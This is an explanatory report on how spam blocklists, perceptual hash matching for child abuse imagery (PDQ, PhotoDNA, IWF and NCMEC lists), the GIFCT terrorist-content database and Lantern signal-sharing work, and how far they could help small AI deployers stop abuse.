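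How often a list flags genuine mail matters at least as much as how much spam it catches. Intra2net, a German software company, tests lists on real mail from a few of its business customers and records both the spam and the genuine mail that each list flags. Intra2net's *Data Processing and Interpretation* compares two hypothetical lists. One catches 70% of spam and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine mail, while the other catches 90% and wrongly flags 10%. In an office that receives 1,000 genuine messages a week, the first list would flag one of them and the second would flag 100, so most offices would be better off with the first even though it catches less spam.

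Using several lists doesn't always add much, either. Intra2net's *Results for xbl.spamhaus.org* covers seven weeks in May and June 2026 and compares DCC with a Spamhaus list of hijacked computers. The two overlapped by 96%, even though DCC counts copies of a message and the Spamhaus list uses the sender's address. The Spamhaus list and Mailspike overlapped by only 43%. In a scoring system like SpamAssassin's, a match is more credible when two lists agree, but an operator looking for spam that its current list misses would want a second list that overlaps less with the first.

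Spammers have adapted by changing addresses. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam sent through residential proxies, services that route traffic through other people's home connections so that each batch can come from a new address. Receiving servers rejected 76% of the messages that reached them. Blocklisted addresses accounted for 30% of the failures and content filters for 69%. Lists still stopped a meaningful amount of spam from senders trying to avoid them, but an operator relying on lists alone would have let in much more.

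In 2005, Prakash had expected something like this. He thought spammers would register many domains and drop each one once it got a bad reputation, and that a system had to react fast enough to make replacing them too expensive. He was more worried about spam from hijacked computers inside reputable networks, because blocking a whole network would also block its legitimate users' mail.

### Wrong listings and refused mail

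Blocklists also harmed legitimate senders. Someone who rents a cloud server may get an address that a spammer used last week. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) cites earlier work which found that addresses involved in spam stayed on blocklists for an average of 20 to 30 days. The new tenant could therefore have mail refused for weeks because of the previous user's spam.

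Getting mail delivered from a home server is harder. Intra2net's *Results for pbl.spamhaus.org* describes the Policy Block List as a way for networks to enforce their own rules on customer connections. In SpamAssassin's score file, a match on that list adds 3.335 points, a sender name that looks like a home connection adds 0.982, and wording that the filter's learning component can't classify either way adds 0.8. These add up to 5.117, so an ordinary letter from a home server can be marked as spam even if it contains nothing suspicious.

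Big mailbox providers make this worse, because a small server that can't reach their users is much less useful. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, argue that large providers' filters set delivery standards which smaller operators can't match. They say inboxes improved substantially, but people lost any organised way to challenge how the filtering worked. They partly blame the industry forum on email delivery, M3AAWG, for keeping outsiders away from standard-setting. Their study compares histories, so it doesn't show how often genuine mail gets refused. They also acknowledge that better filters and more determined spammers could explain much of the change. Still, small operators seem to be worse off as senders, even though shared lists helped them filter the mail they receive.

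List operators reply that they only publish information, and that the receiving server decides what to do with it. Rhyolite Software tells senders to complain to whoever rejected their mail. It says that only recipients can judge whether they asked for a message, and that the opinions of bulk senders "are irrelevant". It also warns that asking for removal may get the sender added to a blacklist. This is rude, but there is a reasonable point behind it, because spam would be much harder to block if spammers could argue their way off every list.

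The reply works best when an administrator has chosen a list knowing its policy. It is weaker for lists that are enabled by default, since the administrator may not know they exist. The features that let operators without staff use the tools also make it unlikely that anyone at the receiving end will notice a wrong listing or have time to fix it. Levine warns that anyone who uses a list hands part of the management of their server to the list's operator. Some list operators closed their lists by listing every address on the internet, which could make a server relying on such a list reject all its incoming mail.

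Some senders sued the organisations that listed them as spammers. In 2006 e360 Insight, a US marketing company, won a default judgment of $11.7 million against Spamhaus, a British organisation that had listed it, after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. The federal appeals court in Chicago cut the award to $3 in 2011. Spamhaus survived, but five years of litigation could easily shut down a list run by a few volunteers.

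### Would the same approach work for AI abuse?

Some of this approach would also work for AI. Small deployers could get free lookups through a single simple query, and the makers of software for running open-weight models could ship a check that is switched on by default. *DNSBL Practice* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) describes how operators have also used DNS lists outside email, for example to control access to chat servers and websites. A small AI deployer could already look up the IP address of each new visitor in such a list.

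A tutoring site would have to choose its list carefully. If it refused every address on ZEN, it would turn away many students working from home, because ZEN includes the Policy Block List, which covers their connections. Those addresses are suspicious to a mail server, but many of a website's customers use them. Someone therefore has to check that even a free, well-maintained list is suitable for the site.

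A bigger difference is that spam has to go to many people to make money, which is why counting copies works. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs only one picture, and because that picture is new, no server would count more than one copy. Some AI abuse does repeat, such as known abuse images, which perceptual hashes can find, or a script that a fraudster reuses on many victims. But much of what a model generates is unique to one user.

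Spam also reaches people who don't want it, and their annoyance motivates them to report it. Razor had over a million people reporting messages, according to Prakash. When a user asks an image app for something abusive and gets it, only that user sees the result, and they won't report it. The victim may learn about the picture much later, on another service, and not know which app made it.

Keeping and studying spam was lawful, so volunteers could build large collections and test their rules on them. As SURBL notes, the SpamAssassin project publishes weekly figures for how often each rule matches stored spam and genuine mail. Volunteers can't do the same with CSAM, because possessing it is usually a crime, even for someone who wants to improve a filter. A shared collection of some other kinds of AI abuse, such as scam scripts or threatening messages, would usually be legal, though it would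 raise privacy questions.

Small AI deployers also have less incentive to filter than mail operators do. Spam annoys a mail operator's own users, whereas the person in a fake nude is often not a user of the app that made it. A company that blocks the request may lose a paying customer and sees no visible benefit. The threat of suspension by an upstream provider could make up for this, but only for apps built on hosted models.

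Spam filters could work without staff partly because nobody had to follow up on the messages they caught. The filter put a message in the junk folder, and the recipient could retrieve it if it was genuine. A small deployer can automatically block a suspicious prompt in much the same way, and that may be enough for many kinds of abuse. But if it finds what looks like a real picture of child abuse, it has to do more than move the file to a folder.

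## How does hash matching work, and what can it find in AI-generated images?

Hash matching is a child-safety tool that resembles an email blocklist. Specialists have already judged the material, so a deployer only has to look up each file's fingerprint, or hash, in a list. Unlike an email address, one abuse picture may circulate in thousands of slightly different copies, so a useful fingerprint has to stay nearly the same across those copies and still differ from the fingerprints of innocent pictures.

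### Exact and perceptual fingerprints

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from the exact contents of a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different string. Changing a single pixel is enough, according to *Our Methodology and Data Standards* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed. If a messaging app compresses a picture before sending it, the new file's hash therefore no longer matches the original's, even if nobody was trying to evade detection.

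Exact hashes are still worth checking because they are quick and practically never match the wrong file. A perceptual hash is slower and less certain, but it recognises altered copies. *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026) gives an example using PDQ, a perceptual hash with 256 bits (ones and zeros). Heavy compression changed 2 bits of a picture's hash, making the picture much smaller changed 10, and adding visual noise changed 14. The hash of a different picture differed in 120 bits.

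### How PDQ makes a fingerprint

Meta, then called Facebook, published PDQ's code in August 2019, so anyone can read and run it. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits an older method, pHash, as the inspiration for PDQ. PDQ works in five steps.

1. It shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. It replaces each pixel's colour with a brightness value. pkg.go.dev's *gopdq* (2026), the documentation for a free version of PDQ, gives the weights as 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue.
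3. It blurs the result and shrinks it again, to a grid of 64 by 64 values.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine texture. It keeps 256 of the coarsest patterns, a 16 by 16 block, and discards the rest.
5. It finds the median strength of those 256 patterns, then writes a 1 for each pattern above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

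Compression and resizing mostly affect fine texture, which PDQ has discarded by the end of step 4. A photo of a dark sofa against a bright wall has the same broad layout of light and dark at any size. Comparing each value with the median also helps, because raising the contrast of the whole picture scales all 256 values and their median together, so few of the bits should change.

PDQ also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, which is low for pictures with few features, such as a photo of a nearly blank wall. The gopdq documentation advises discarding hashes that score below 50.

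### How close do two fingerprints have to be?

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. For example, 1011 and 1001 have a distance of 1. Under Meta's documentation, as reported by another package on pkg.go.dev, two PDQ hashes match if their distance is 31 or less. Some users set the limit at 30, which makes almost no difference because splitting at the median normally gives every hash 128 ones and 128 zeros, and two such hashes always differ in an even number of places.

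This limit works well for copies changed by ordinary handling. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested PDQ on 225,887 images that Australian police had reviewed and classed as child exploitation material. They converted each image to a randomly chosen file format, and 99.96% of the copies had hashes within 30 bits of the original's. This is good evidence because the test used real case files, which few tests of safety tools do, but it covers only mild changes.

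The limit must also be low enough that unrelated pictures don't match. If each bit were an independent coin toss, two hashes would differ in 128 of their 256 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A distance of 31 is 97 below that average, or about 12 standard deviations. The chance of two random hashes being that close would be roughly 1 in 10³⁷, so a company could compare a billion uploads with a list of 3 million entries and expect no false matches.

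Hashes of real photographs are less random than coin tosses. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared about 50 million pairs of Flickr photos. The average distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation 8.2, almost exactly as the theory predicts. But the closest pair differed by only 10 bits, while coin tosses would have made the closest pair differ by more than 80. McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates, so those two photos may have been near-copies or consecutive shots of one scene, and the result doesn't prove that PDQ confuses unrelated pictures.

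*MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training AI models, gives a clearer example of how hashes can confuse unrelated pictures. It used pHash, which works much like PDQ but has only 64 bits, to remove duplicates, and found groups of unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit. This happens because the hash records only the broad layout of light and dark. One group had a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each a small object on a plain background. Another had a shoe and an SD card centred on white.

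PDQ keeps four times as many bits, so it should make this mistake much less often, but it has the same weakness. Dalins and colleagues found that some bits were 1 more often than others, particularly among the abuse images, probably because pictures of one kind tend to share a composition. An app that handles lawful pornography might therefore get more false matches than one that handles holiday photos.

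Even a tiny error rate can produce many false matches, because software compares each upload with every entry on the list. If one unrelated pair in 100 million matched, a list of 3.2 million entries would wrongly flag about 3% of uploads. An image app handling 10,000 pictures a day would get about 320 false matches. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) found that 64-bit hashes couldn't achieve even that error rate, however strict the limit, because too many different pictures had identical hashes.

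McKeown and Buchanan made 50 million comparisons, about as many as it takes to check 16 uploads against a list of 3.2 million hashes. That is too few to estimate PDQ's false-match rate at the scale on which companies use it.

### PhotoDNA and the lists

PhotoDNA, the perceptual hash that companies use most against CSAM, is ten years older than its open competitor, PDQ. Microsoft co-developed it and in 2009 made it available for fighting child exploitation. It is free, but users have to sign a licence, and Microsoft hasn't published the details of how it works. McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their tests because they couldn't readily get it. Outsiders therefore know less about PhotoDNA's accuracy than about PDQ's.

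Hash matching needs a list of known hashes to compare against. The IWF began hashing images in 2015, and Childnet's *IWF launch the Hash List* (2015) reported that August that the IWF planned to share the hashes with companies such as Google, Facebook and Twitter. By the end of 2025 the list had 3,224,085 entries, about 95% of them images and the rest videos, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. The IWF added 317,101 entries that year.

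The IWF has 14 assessors who check every entry by looking at the picture, grading its severity under British law and recording details such as the child's apparent age. A separate team of five, which reports to a different director, checks their work. Much of the material comes from a British police database. In 2025 the assessors examined more than 600,000 police files and rejected a significant proportion, some because they weren't criminal under British law and others because the assessors couldn't be certain that the person was a child. This caution keeps wrong entries off the list, but it also leaves out some real abuse, especially of older teenagers.

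NCMEC adds an image to its own list only after three reviews, according to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*. In 2023 it hired an outside company, Concentrix, to examine all 538,922 images and videos then on the list. Concentrix (2024) used nine moderators and called the work the first audit of its kind.

Other lists may vary in quality. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* notes that NCMEC also hosts lists through which hotlines and companies share hashes of *suspected* abuse material. A small company planning to block matches automatically needs to know which kind of list it has, since the material on these lists may not have been reviewed three times.

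### How a small company gets access

The organisations that maintain hash lists of abuse images vet their users, unlike spam blocklists, which anyone can query. Vetting is probably unavoidable, because an offender with free access to a list could use it to learn which images companies can detect.

| Tool | Who can get it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ | Anyone | Free code, with no list of abuse material |
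| PhotoDNA | Companies of any size that apply | Free under licence; the company still needs a list |
| IWF Hash List | IWF members | Comes with membership |
| Image Intercept | Smaller companies that the IWF accepts | Free up to 1 million checks a month; includes the IWF list |

Image Intercept comes closest to what a small deployer needs. The IWF launched it in 2025 with British government funding. A company adds code to its site, and the tool checks each upload against the IWF's list using PhotoDNA and exact hashes. IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025) recommended it to people who run small servers in the fediverse, a network of independent social media sites. An app that checked 10,000 uploads and 10,000 generated images a day would make about 600,000 checks a month, well within the free limit.

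Companies using the tool checked 12,607,541 files in 2025 and found 16,339 matches, or about 0.13% of files, according to the IWF's *Image Intercept*. Even if every match had been wrong, the tool would have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of files than the 1% for the invented classifier in the earlier example of an image app. The true error rate is presumably far lower than 0.13%, since the IWF describes the matches as confirmed. The figures don't show how much abuse the tool missed. They also come from companies that chose to apply, some of which already knew they had a problem. The owner of one image-hosting site, Zupimages, says the authorities had suspended its service over CSAM before it adopted the tool.

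The Tech Coalition, a child-safety alliance, issues free PhotoDNA licences to members and non-members, and says it typically replies within a week. According to its *Annual transparency report 2025*, 37 of the 57 members that answered a survey used PhotoDNA, 21 used Thorn's Safer Hash, and 13 used PDQ. Seventeen had their own hashing systems, and many companies used more than one tool. PDQ is the easiest of these for an outsider to obtain, yet far fewer members used it than PhotoDNA, perhaps because an existing stock of compatible hashes matters more to companies than open code. But these members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, so the survey is weak evidence of what a three-person company would do.

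The alliance also runs Pathways, a free programme of advice and tools for non-members. Eighty companies took part in 2025, and at most 41 of them obtained PhotoDNA licences. Six participants later became full members, including Stability AI, which makes image-generation models. The programme seems useful to AI companies, but 80 is few compared with the thousands of small deployers. Pathways is open to employees of tech companies that host users' content or communications, so a hobbyist offering an open-weight model from a home server may not qualify.

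Even a company with both a tool and a list may find that they are incompatible. PDQ and PhotoDNA produce different fingerprints, and software can't convert one into the other because neither contains the original picture. Somebody who lawfully holds the picture has to hash it again. The problem has been worse for video because companies use several competing formats. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes a project that the coalition started in 2022 with NCMEC, Google and Meta to make NCMEC's video list usable in more of these formats. The project has hashed more than 784,000 videos since it began, including 435,000 in 2025. A small company could never do this itself because it would need to possess the videos.

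### What matching can do for an AI deployer

The most obvious use of hash matching is to screen uploads. If a user uploads a known abuse picture to a photo-editing app and asks for a new background, the app can hash the file, find the match and refuse the request before the model runs. The same check works on reference images, which users supply to show a model the face, pose or style they want.

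Many of the AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025 involved uploaded files. NCMEC hasn't said how many of those files were already on a hash list, so the share that a small deployer could have caught by matching is unknown. Matching doesn't help a service that handles only text.

A deployer that trains its own image model can also check its training images. On the laptop that Dalins and colleagues used, PDQ took about 0.08 seconds for most images, so hashing 100,000 would take a little over two hours. The IWF reports that people often train models on images of real victims, and matching lets a deployer remove many of the known ones before training. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can't do this, because the download contains the model's parameters but not its training images.

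Nearly all of Amazon's million reports to NCMEC came from these checks. The company removed the matching files before training, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. Its deliberately loose threshold made more sense for filtering training data than for reporting, because a false match removes only one harmless picture out of millions, while a false report wastes the time of NCMEC and the police.

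Matching can also find AI-generated pictures that are already in circulation. British law treats generated images that look like photographs the same way as photographs, so the IWF adds them to its main list after assessing them. In 2025 it found 4,586 among the 449,298 abuse images it recorded, about 1%, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. When someone reposts one of these, a site that checks the list can block it without knowing that a model made it. Cartoon-style and other non-photographic images go on a separate list, so a company that checked only the main one would miss them.

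A deployer can keep its own list of pictures it has judged abusive, as 18 Tech Coalition members do. This stops people from uploading the same pictures again, and the deployer doesn't need anyone's permission to do it. However, someone at the company has to judge each picture first.

### Why a new picture doesn't match

When an image model produces a new abuse picture, no analyst has seen it, so its hash isn't on any list. Its PDQ hash will typically differ from any given entry in about 128 of its 256 bits, as the hash of a holiday photo would. This holds even if the picture shows a child who appears in thousands of listed images, because the hash records only the layout of light and dark, which changes with a new pose in a new room. It doesn't record who is in the picture or what is happening.

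Hash matching also fails when a user asks an app to turn an ordinary photo into a nude. The original is lawful, so it isn't on an abuse list, and the resulting image is new. *CaseLinker* (2026), which describes software for studying child-exploitation cases, calls hash systems highly effective at finding known material but "fundamentally limited" because they can't detect anything new.

Faster human review wouldn't solve this. An app that generates 10,000 images a day makes 3.65 million a year, more than the IWF's list accumulated in its first decade. Almost all of those images may be harmless, but nobody can tell which from their hashes. By the time an analyst has seen and hashed an abusive one, the user who wanted it already has it.

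Checking outputs against a hash list can still catch a few cases. A model might return a near-copy of an uploaded abuse image that the first check missed, or reproduce an image from its training data. These checks cost little if the deployer already has the tool. The deployer would need a classifier to find other abuse images.

Hash matching can also miss known pictures. Some alterations leave a picture recognisable to a person but push its hash past the limit, and McKeown and Buchanan found that every algorithm they tested failed on some images. Dalins and colleagues calculated that one way of catching heavily altered copies would mean raising PDQ's limit to nearly 60. But McKeown and Buchanan also compared supposedly unrelated pictures and found at least one pair only 52 bits apart, which a limit of 60 would have matched. A deployer with nobody to review matches would do better to keep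 the limit at 31 and accept that a determined user may get a known picture through.

Image hashes also can't help hosting sites recognise a model trained to make abuse images. A site can block exact copies of a known model file, but after even a slight change to the file, its exact hash no longer matches. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses fingerprints that might identify an altered model, for example by comparing the outputs of two models, but treats their use against abusive models as an open research problem.

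## What did the shared database of terrorist content achieve?

Technology companies also use hash matching against terrorist propaganda. The main shared database belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Trained assessors compile the IWF's list of abuse images, but GIFCT mostly relies on its member companies to decide what goes into the database.

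The companies had resisted the idea a year earlier. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) recounts that executives worried lawful speech would end up in a joint database, because people disagree far more about what counts as terrorist content than about what counts as CSAM. One executive expected governments to "all come knocking" once they heard about it. The companies changed course after attacks in Paris and Brussels, when European Union legislators threatened to pass laws if they didn't act voluntarily.

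### How an item moves through the database

Suppose a moderator at a video site that belongs to GIFCT finds a clip of an armed group celebrating a bombing. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* and GIFCT's page on the database describe what happens next.

1. The site computes a hash of the clip. The database accepts both exact hashes and perceptual ones such as PDQ.
2. The moderator checks the clip against GIFCT's taxonomy, the criteria for what belongs in the database. They cover who produced the material and what kind of terrorist behaviour it involves.
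3. The site adds the hash with labels, for example that the clip is a video, that a particular group made it and that it glorifies a terrorist act. The site doesn't share the uploader's details.
4. Someone later uploads the same clip to a file-sharing service that also uses the database. The service hashes the upload, finds the match and sends the clip to a human reviewer.
5. The reviewer decides what to do under the service's own rules. If a researcher uploaded the clip for colleagues to study, the service might leave it up. The service can also record whether it agrees with the label, and other participating members can see its feedback.

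The taxonomy originally covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. GIFCT widened it in 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. If attackers film their violence, GIFCT's board can now activate a procedure that lets members add hashes of the footage under a label for that attack. After a review in 2021, GIFCT expanded the taxonomy to include attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda documents and links to pages that host such material.

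### What the figures show

The database has grown more slowly than its headline number suggests. The table compares the 2025 figures with those in GIFCT's report for 2024.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 33 | 39 |
| Hashes | about 2.3 million | about 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | about 408,000 | about 408,000 |
| Hashes with feedback from members | about 2% | about 2% |

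The database has about six hashes for every distinct item, presumably because edited or recompressed copies of a video get their own hashes. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items stayed the same to the nearest thousand. The published figures don't show whether most of the new hashes were for further copies of material already there, or whether new items replaced a similar number that members removed. In 2024, by contrast, distinct items rose by 38,000 while the total number of hashes fell slightly.

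A single attack can also account for a large share of the hashes. In June 2022, attackers in Udaipur, India, released a video of themselves killing a man. The database holds 119,764 hashes from that attack, which is 39.5% of all hashes with an incident label and about 5% of the whole database. It holds 90,772 from the Christchurch attack and three from a 2023 shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky. These numbers may reflect how many altered copies circulated or how thoroughly members hashed them, but they don't measure how serious an attack was.

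Members' feedback is more useful for judging quality. They have commented on about 2% of hashes, or roughly 48,000, and the vast majority of comments agreed with the label. But members choose which hashes to comment on, so this isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate among the other 98%. GIFCT (2024) described workshops it had held to encourage labelling and feedback, yet the share was still 2% at the end of 2025. By comparison, Concentrix examined every item on NCMEC's list of abuse images.

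It is hard to say how much terrorist material the database has stopped. Douek pointed out in 2020 that counting added hashes rewards companies for adding more, whether or not the hashes are accurate. GIFCT's 2025 report still counts hashes and gives no total for matches, removals or mistakes. (The IWF does publish the number of checks and matches for its Image Intercept tool.)

The best evidence comes from particular attacks, and it isn't strong. Observers credited GIFCT with keeping the livestream of a 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, from going viral, but Douek notes that outsiders couldn't verify the companies' account. In 2022, Twitch cut off a gunman's livestream in Buffalo, New York, within two minutes. *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022) uses the case to show why one company's quick response isn't enough, since copies reappear elsewhere. Members have since added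 46,280 hashes for Buffalo. They clearly use the database in emergencies, but outsiders can't tell how many copies it caught.

### Can a small company use it?

One small operator did benefit. Mariusz Żurawek was running JustPaste.it, a free site for sharing text and images, by himself in Poland when Islamic State supporters began using it for propaganda. He struggled to moderate material in Arabic, and one option was to remove everything in that language. Douek reports that joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic way to find the propaganda. However, a case study of the site found that joining took a lot of time, even with outside support and other companies' labels.

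GIFCT has six criteria for membership:

- a public policy that explicitly prohibits terrorist or violent extremist activity;
- the ability to receive, review and act on users' reports and appeals;
- a desire to explore new technical solutions, such as the database;
- regular public transparency reports that include numbers of takedowns;
- a public commitment to human rights that follows the UN's guiding principles for business;
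- support for civil society groups that challenge terrorism and violent extremism.

A three-person company could write the required policy in an afternoon. Handling reports and appeals is harder, because somebody has to do it every week. The transparency report also requires records that a hobbyist running an open-weight model is unlikely to keep.

GIFCT offers applicants free help, and according to its application form, companies needn't meet every criterion when they apply. Advisers then help them draft policies, human-rights statements and transparency reports, and search their services for extremist material. In 2025, six companies in this programme made a public human-rights commitment and three published their first transparency report. This support probably helps an inexperienced company more than access to hashes alone. But it can't provide a permanent reviewer, and GIFCT made membership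 dues compulsory in 2025.

The database appears to be cheap for GIFCT to share. In 2025, GIFCT spent $215,588 on the database and incident response combined, and about $1.2 million on support for members. These figures exclude what each member spends on connecting its service to the database and reviewing matches.

Many members don't use the database. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, but it named only 23 that were using the database or in the process of connecting to it. Those 23 come from 19 separate companies, because the list counts Facebook and Instagram separately from Meta, YouTube separately from Google, and LinkedIn separately from Microsoft. JustPaste.it is on the list, so a very small operator can get access, but most of the others are much larger.

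None of the seven companies that joined in 2025 is on the list. They may need more time to connect, although four of the six that joined in 2024 were already on that year's list. The two reports list the same companies, except that X (formerly Twitter) was removed.

GIFCT classes five members as AI services. Its categories overlap, so the five may include general technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, which are both among the 23 listed users of the database. The list includes no specialist AI companies, although Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025.

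One likely reason is that the database suits services where people post files, and GIFCT says its users focus mainly on such material. An image editor could use it to recognise a propaganda poster that a user uploads, and a hosting site could use it to check what people publish, but it wouldn't recognise a new poster generated by a model. It would also do very little for a text-only chatbot, since only about 200 of the distinct items are texts. An AI company might still join for the briefings on extremist groups and the alerts about attacks.

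### Why terrorist content needs more judgement than CSAM

Unlike CSAM, which is harmful whoever shares it and whatever their purpose, the same terrorist video can be a recruitment tool on one account and evidence of a crime on another. Douek quotes Brian Fishman, then Facebook's head of counterterrorism, who acknowledged that academics, journalists and activists who oppose extremism all have legitimate reasons to share such material. Hash matching can't distinguish between these uses because it only detects whether two files match.

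There is also no agreed definition of terrorism to rely on. GIFCT's *The Definitions and Legislation Project*, a guide for people who do this work, warns about relying only on governments' lists of terrorist groups. Some governments use the word "terrorist" to silence dissent, and the lists can be lopsided. The UN list that GIFCT started with covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so a company that followed it would have missed white supremacist propaganda. GIFCT now acknowledges that the wider counterterrorism field is biased towards Islamist extremism, and gives this as one reason for expanding its taxonomy.

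Applying the current labels still takes a lot of judgement. About 92% of hashes have a label for the type of behaviour involved. Of those labels, 76% are for glorifying terrorist acts and only 2% are for imminent, credible threats. Deciding whether a video glorifies an attack, or merely reports it with sympathy for one side, is often more subjective than deciding whether it threatens one.

### The "content cartel" objection

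Douek uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms work together to remove material or people without adequate oversight. A user whose video breaks one company's rules can normally try another company with different rules. If the companies share their decisions, they may all block the video, and the user may never learn who made the original decision. That decision may also look better founded than it is because several companies appear to agree.

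Douek still thinks cooperation makes sense for CSAM and perhaps for footage of extreme violence, provided there is proper oversight. Small companies can't build good detection tools alone, and without shared ones they may resort to cruder measures, as JustPaste.it nearly did. But for glorification of terrorism, Douek argues that each company should set and defend its own rules in public. If Douek is right, this is a serious problem for GIFCT, since glorification is by far its most common behavioural label.

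GIFCT's main reply is that each member decides for itself whether to remove matched content. This is a good answer for a company like Google, which can afford to have someone look at each match, but a weaker one for a small company. Douek argues that most smaller members won't have time to check individual matches, so they must either accept the larger companies' labels or do without them. If the founder of an image app gets 50 matches a day and has ten minutes to review them, they will probably delete all 50.

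### Secrecy and the spread of errors

Only GIFCT and its participating members can query the database. When Douek wrote, nobody else could find out what was in it or which company had added an item, and no established independent body could audit it. GIFCT has since published its taxonomy and breakdowns of the labels, but these don't let an outsider check whether a particular video belongs in the database.

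There are good reasons not to publish the whole database. BSR, a consultancy that has also advised GIFCT on human rights, warned a similar information-sharing programme that too much openness could help people manipulate it, expose companies to legal scrutiny and attract governments seeking users' data. These risks don't rule out letting a few trusted outsiders examine a sample, and BSR itself suggested sharing some information only with selected groups.

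Shared labels can spread a mistake far beyond the company that made it, and this has happened even with CSAM. In 2008 the IWF added an album cover by the rock band Scorpions to its list. As a result, British internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most users in Britain temporarily could not edit any Wikipedia page.

Mistakes about terrorism are probably more common. In 2019 a French government unit sent the Internet Archive, a digital library, a notice to remove more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda. The list included a page of Project Gutenberg's public-domain books and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. Anyone who opened those pages could see the mistake, but a wrong hash in a shared database is harder to notice because the hash doesn't reveal the original picture.

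The most serious losses involve evidence of war crimes. The Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of human-rights abuses in Syria, has fought with YouTube over the deletion of more than 100,000 of its videos. The deletions show that YouTube, one of GIFCT's founders, made such errors on a large scale, but Douek doesn't trace them to GIFCT's database, so they don't prove that shared hashes destroyed evidence. If YouTube had also shared hashes of the wrongly deleted videos, other members could have removed the copies that activists posted elsewhere.

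Such a mistake can be hard to correct. GIFCT gives four reasons why a member might withdraw a hash: the member's own review, feedback from another member, a change in how extremists use the material, and the deletion of the original file. Companies delete originals when their retention periods end, and after that nobody at the company can check whether the label was right. The member may then withdraw the hash, but GIFCT doesn't say it has to. A successful appeal by a user isn't on the list, although an appeal could presumably prompt a review. Douek had proposed that a successful challenge on one service should feed back into the shared database, so that users wouldn't have to fight the same decision at every company.

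### What GIFCT has changed

GIFCT became an independent organisation in 2020, after criticism that the founding companies controlled it. GIFCT (2021) centred its review of the taxonomy on a human-rights assessment by BSR. In 2024 it commissioned a study of the database from START, an American terrorism research consortium, and in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* it promised to carry out the recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025.

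GIFCT has also opened its board to other members. Until the end of 2025, the board consisted only of founding companies, which also provided GIFCT's operating budget. Members elected Discord and Twitch to join for 2026, and GIFCT (2026) described plans for one more elected seat. Neither Discord nor Twitch is small, however, and the remaining founders keep their seats. A separate committee of 18 experts from governments and civil society advises GIFCT.

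These reforms do more to address the complaint about who controls GIFCT than the complaint about errors. The share of hashes with feedback hasn't risen, and outsiders still can't estimate how many labels are wrong.

### X's departure

X left GIFCT in 2025, eight years after helping to found it. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its internal trust-and-safety work. Only members can use the database, so X gave up access to new hashes, and the remaining members lost a major source of information about what extremists post.

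Because membership was voluntary, GIFCT could not stop X from leaving, but it survived the loss. The total number of hashes rose that year, and membership reached 44 by November 2026. Still, companies stay only while they think membership is worthwhile. GIFCT's *Membership* page promises greater credibility with policymakers, which is much more valuable to a company that legislators are threatening to regulate than to a three-person AI company that no legislator has heard of.

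Companies that don't want to act against extremists can stay out of GIFCT. In the 2024 report, Ghayda Hassan, who then chaired the advisory committee, wrote that GIFCT needed creative ways to engage platforms that were at higher risk and less interested in regulation.

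## Can companies warn one another about abusive users?

A shared database of files is little help when a model makes a new picture for every request, but a user's details change much less. Suppose an image generator bans a man for trying to make nude pictures of a 14-year-old neighbour. He can open an account with a competitor within minutes, but he may well use the same email address, payment account and prompt. If the first company passed those details on, the second would at least know to look at him.

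### How Lantern works

Companies warn one another mainly through Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023 after a two-year pilot. It deals only with child sexual exploitation. Participants send one another signals, which the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023* divides into two types. Content signals include hashes, web addresses that host abuse material, and code words that offenders use. Incident signals concern behaviour, such as grooming or selling CSAM, and can include the person's email address or username.

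In the example, someone at the first image generator has to confirm that the man broke its child-safety rules. The company then uploads his email address with a tag from Lantern's list of definitions. One definition covers AI-altered pictures of real children. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, a company can send a signal to selected participants instead of all of them.

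The second company isn't allowed to ban him just because his address is in Lantern. Its staff must review the signal and his account, and can act only if they find a breach of the company's own rules. If he has signed up but hasn't yet asked for anything abusive, the company may have to wait, unless its rules also cover what users do elsewhere.

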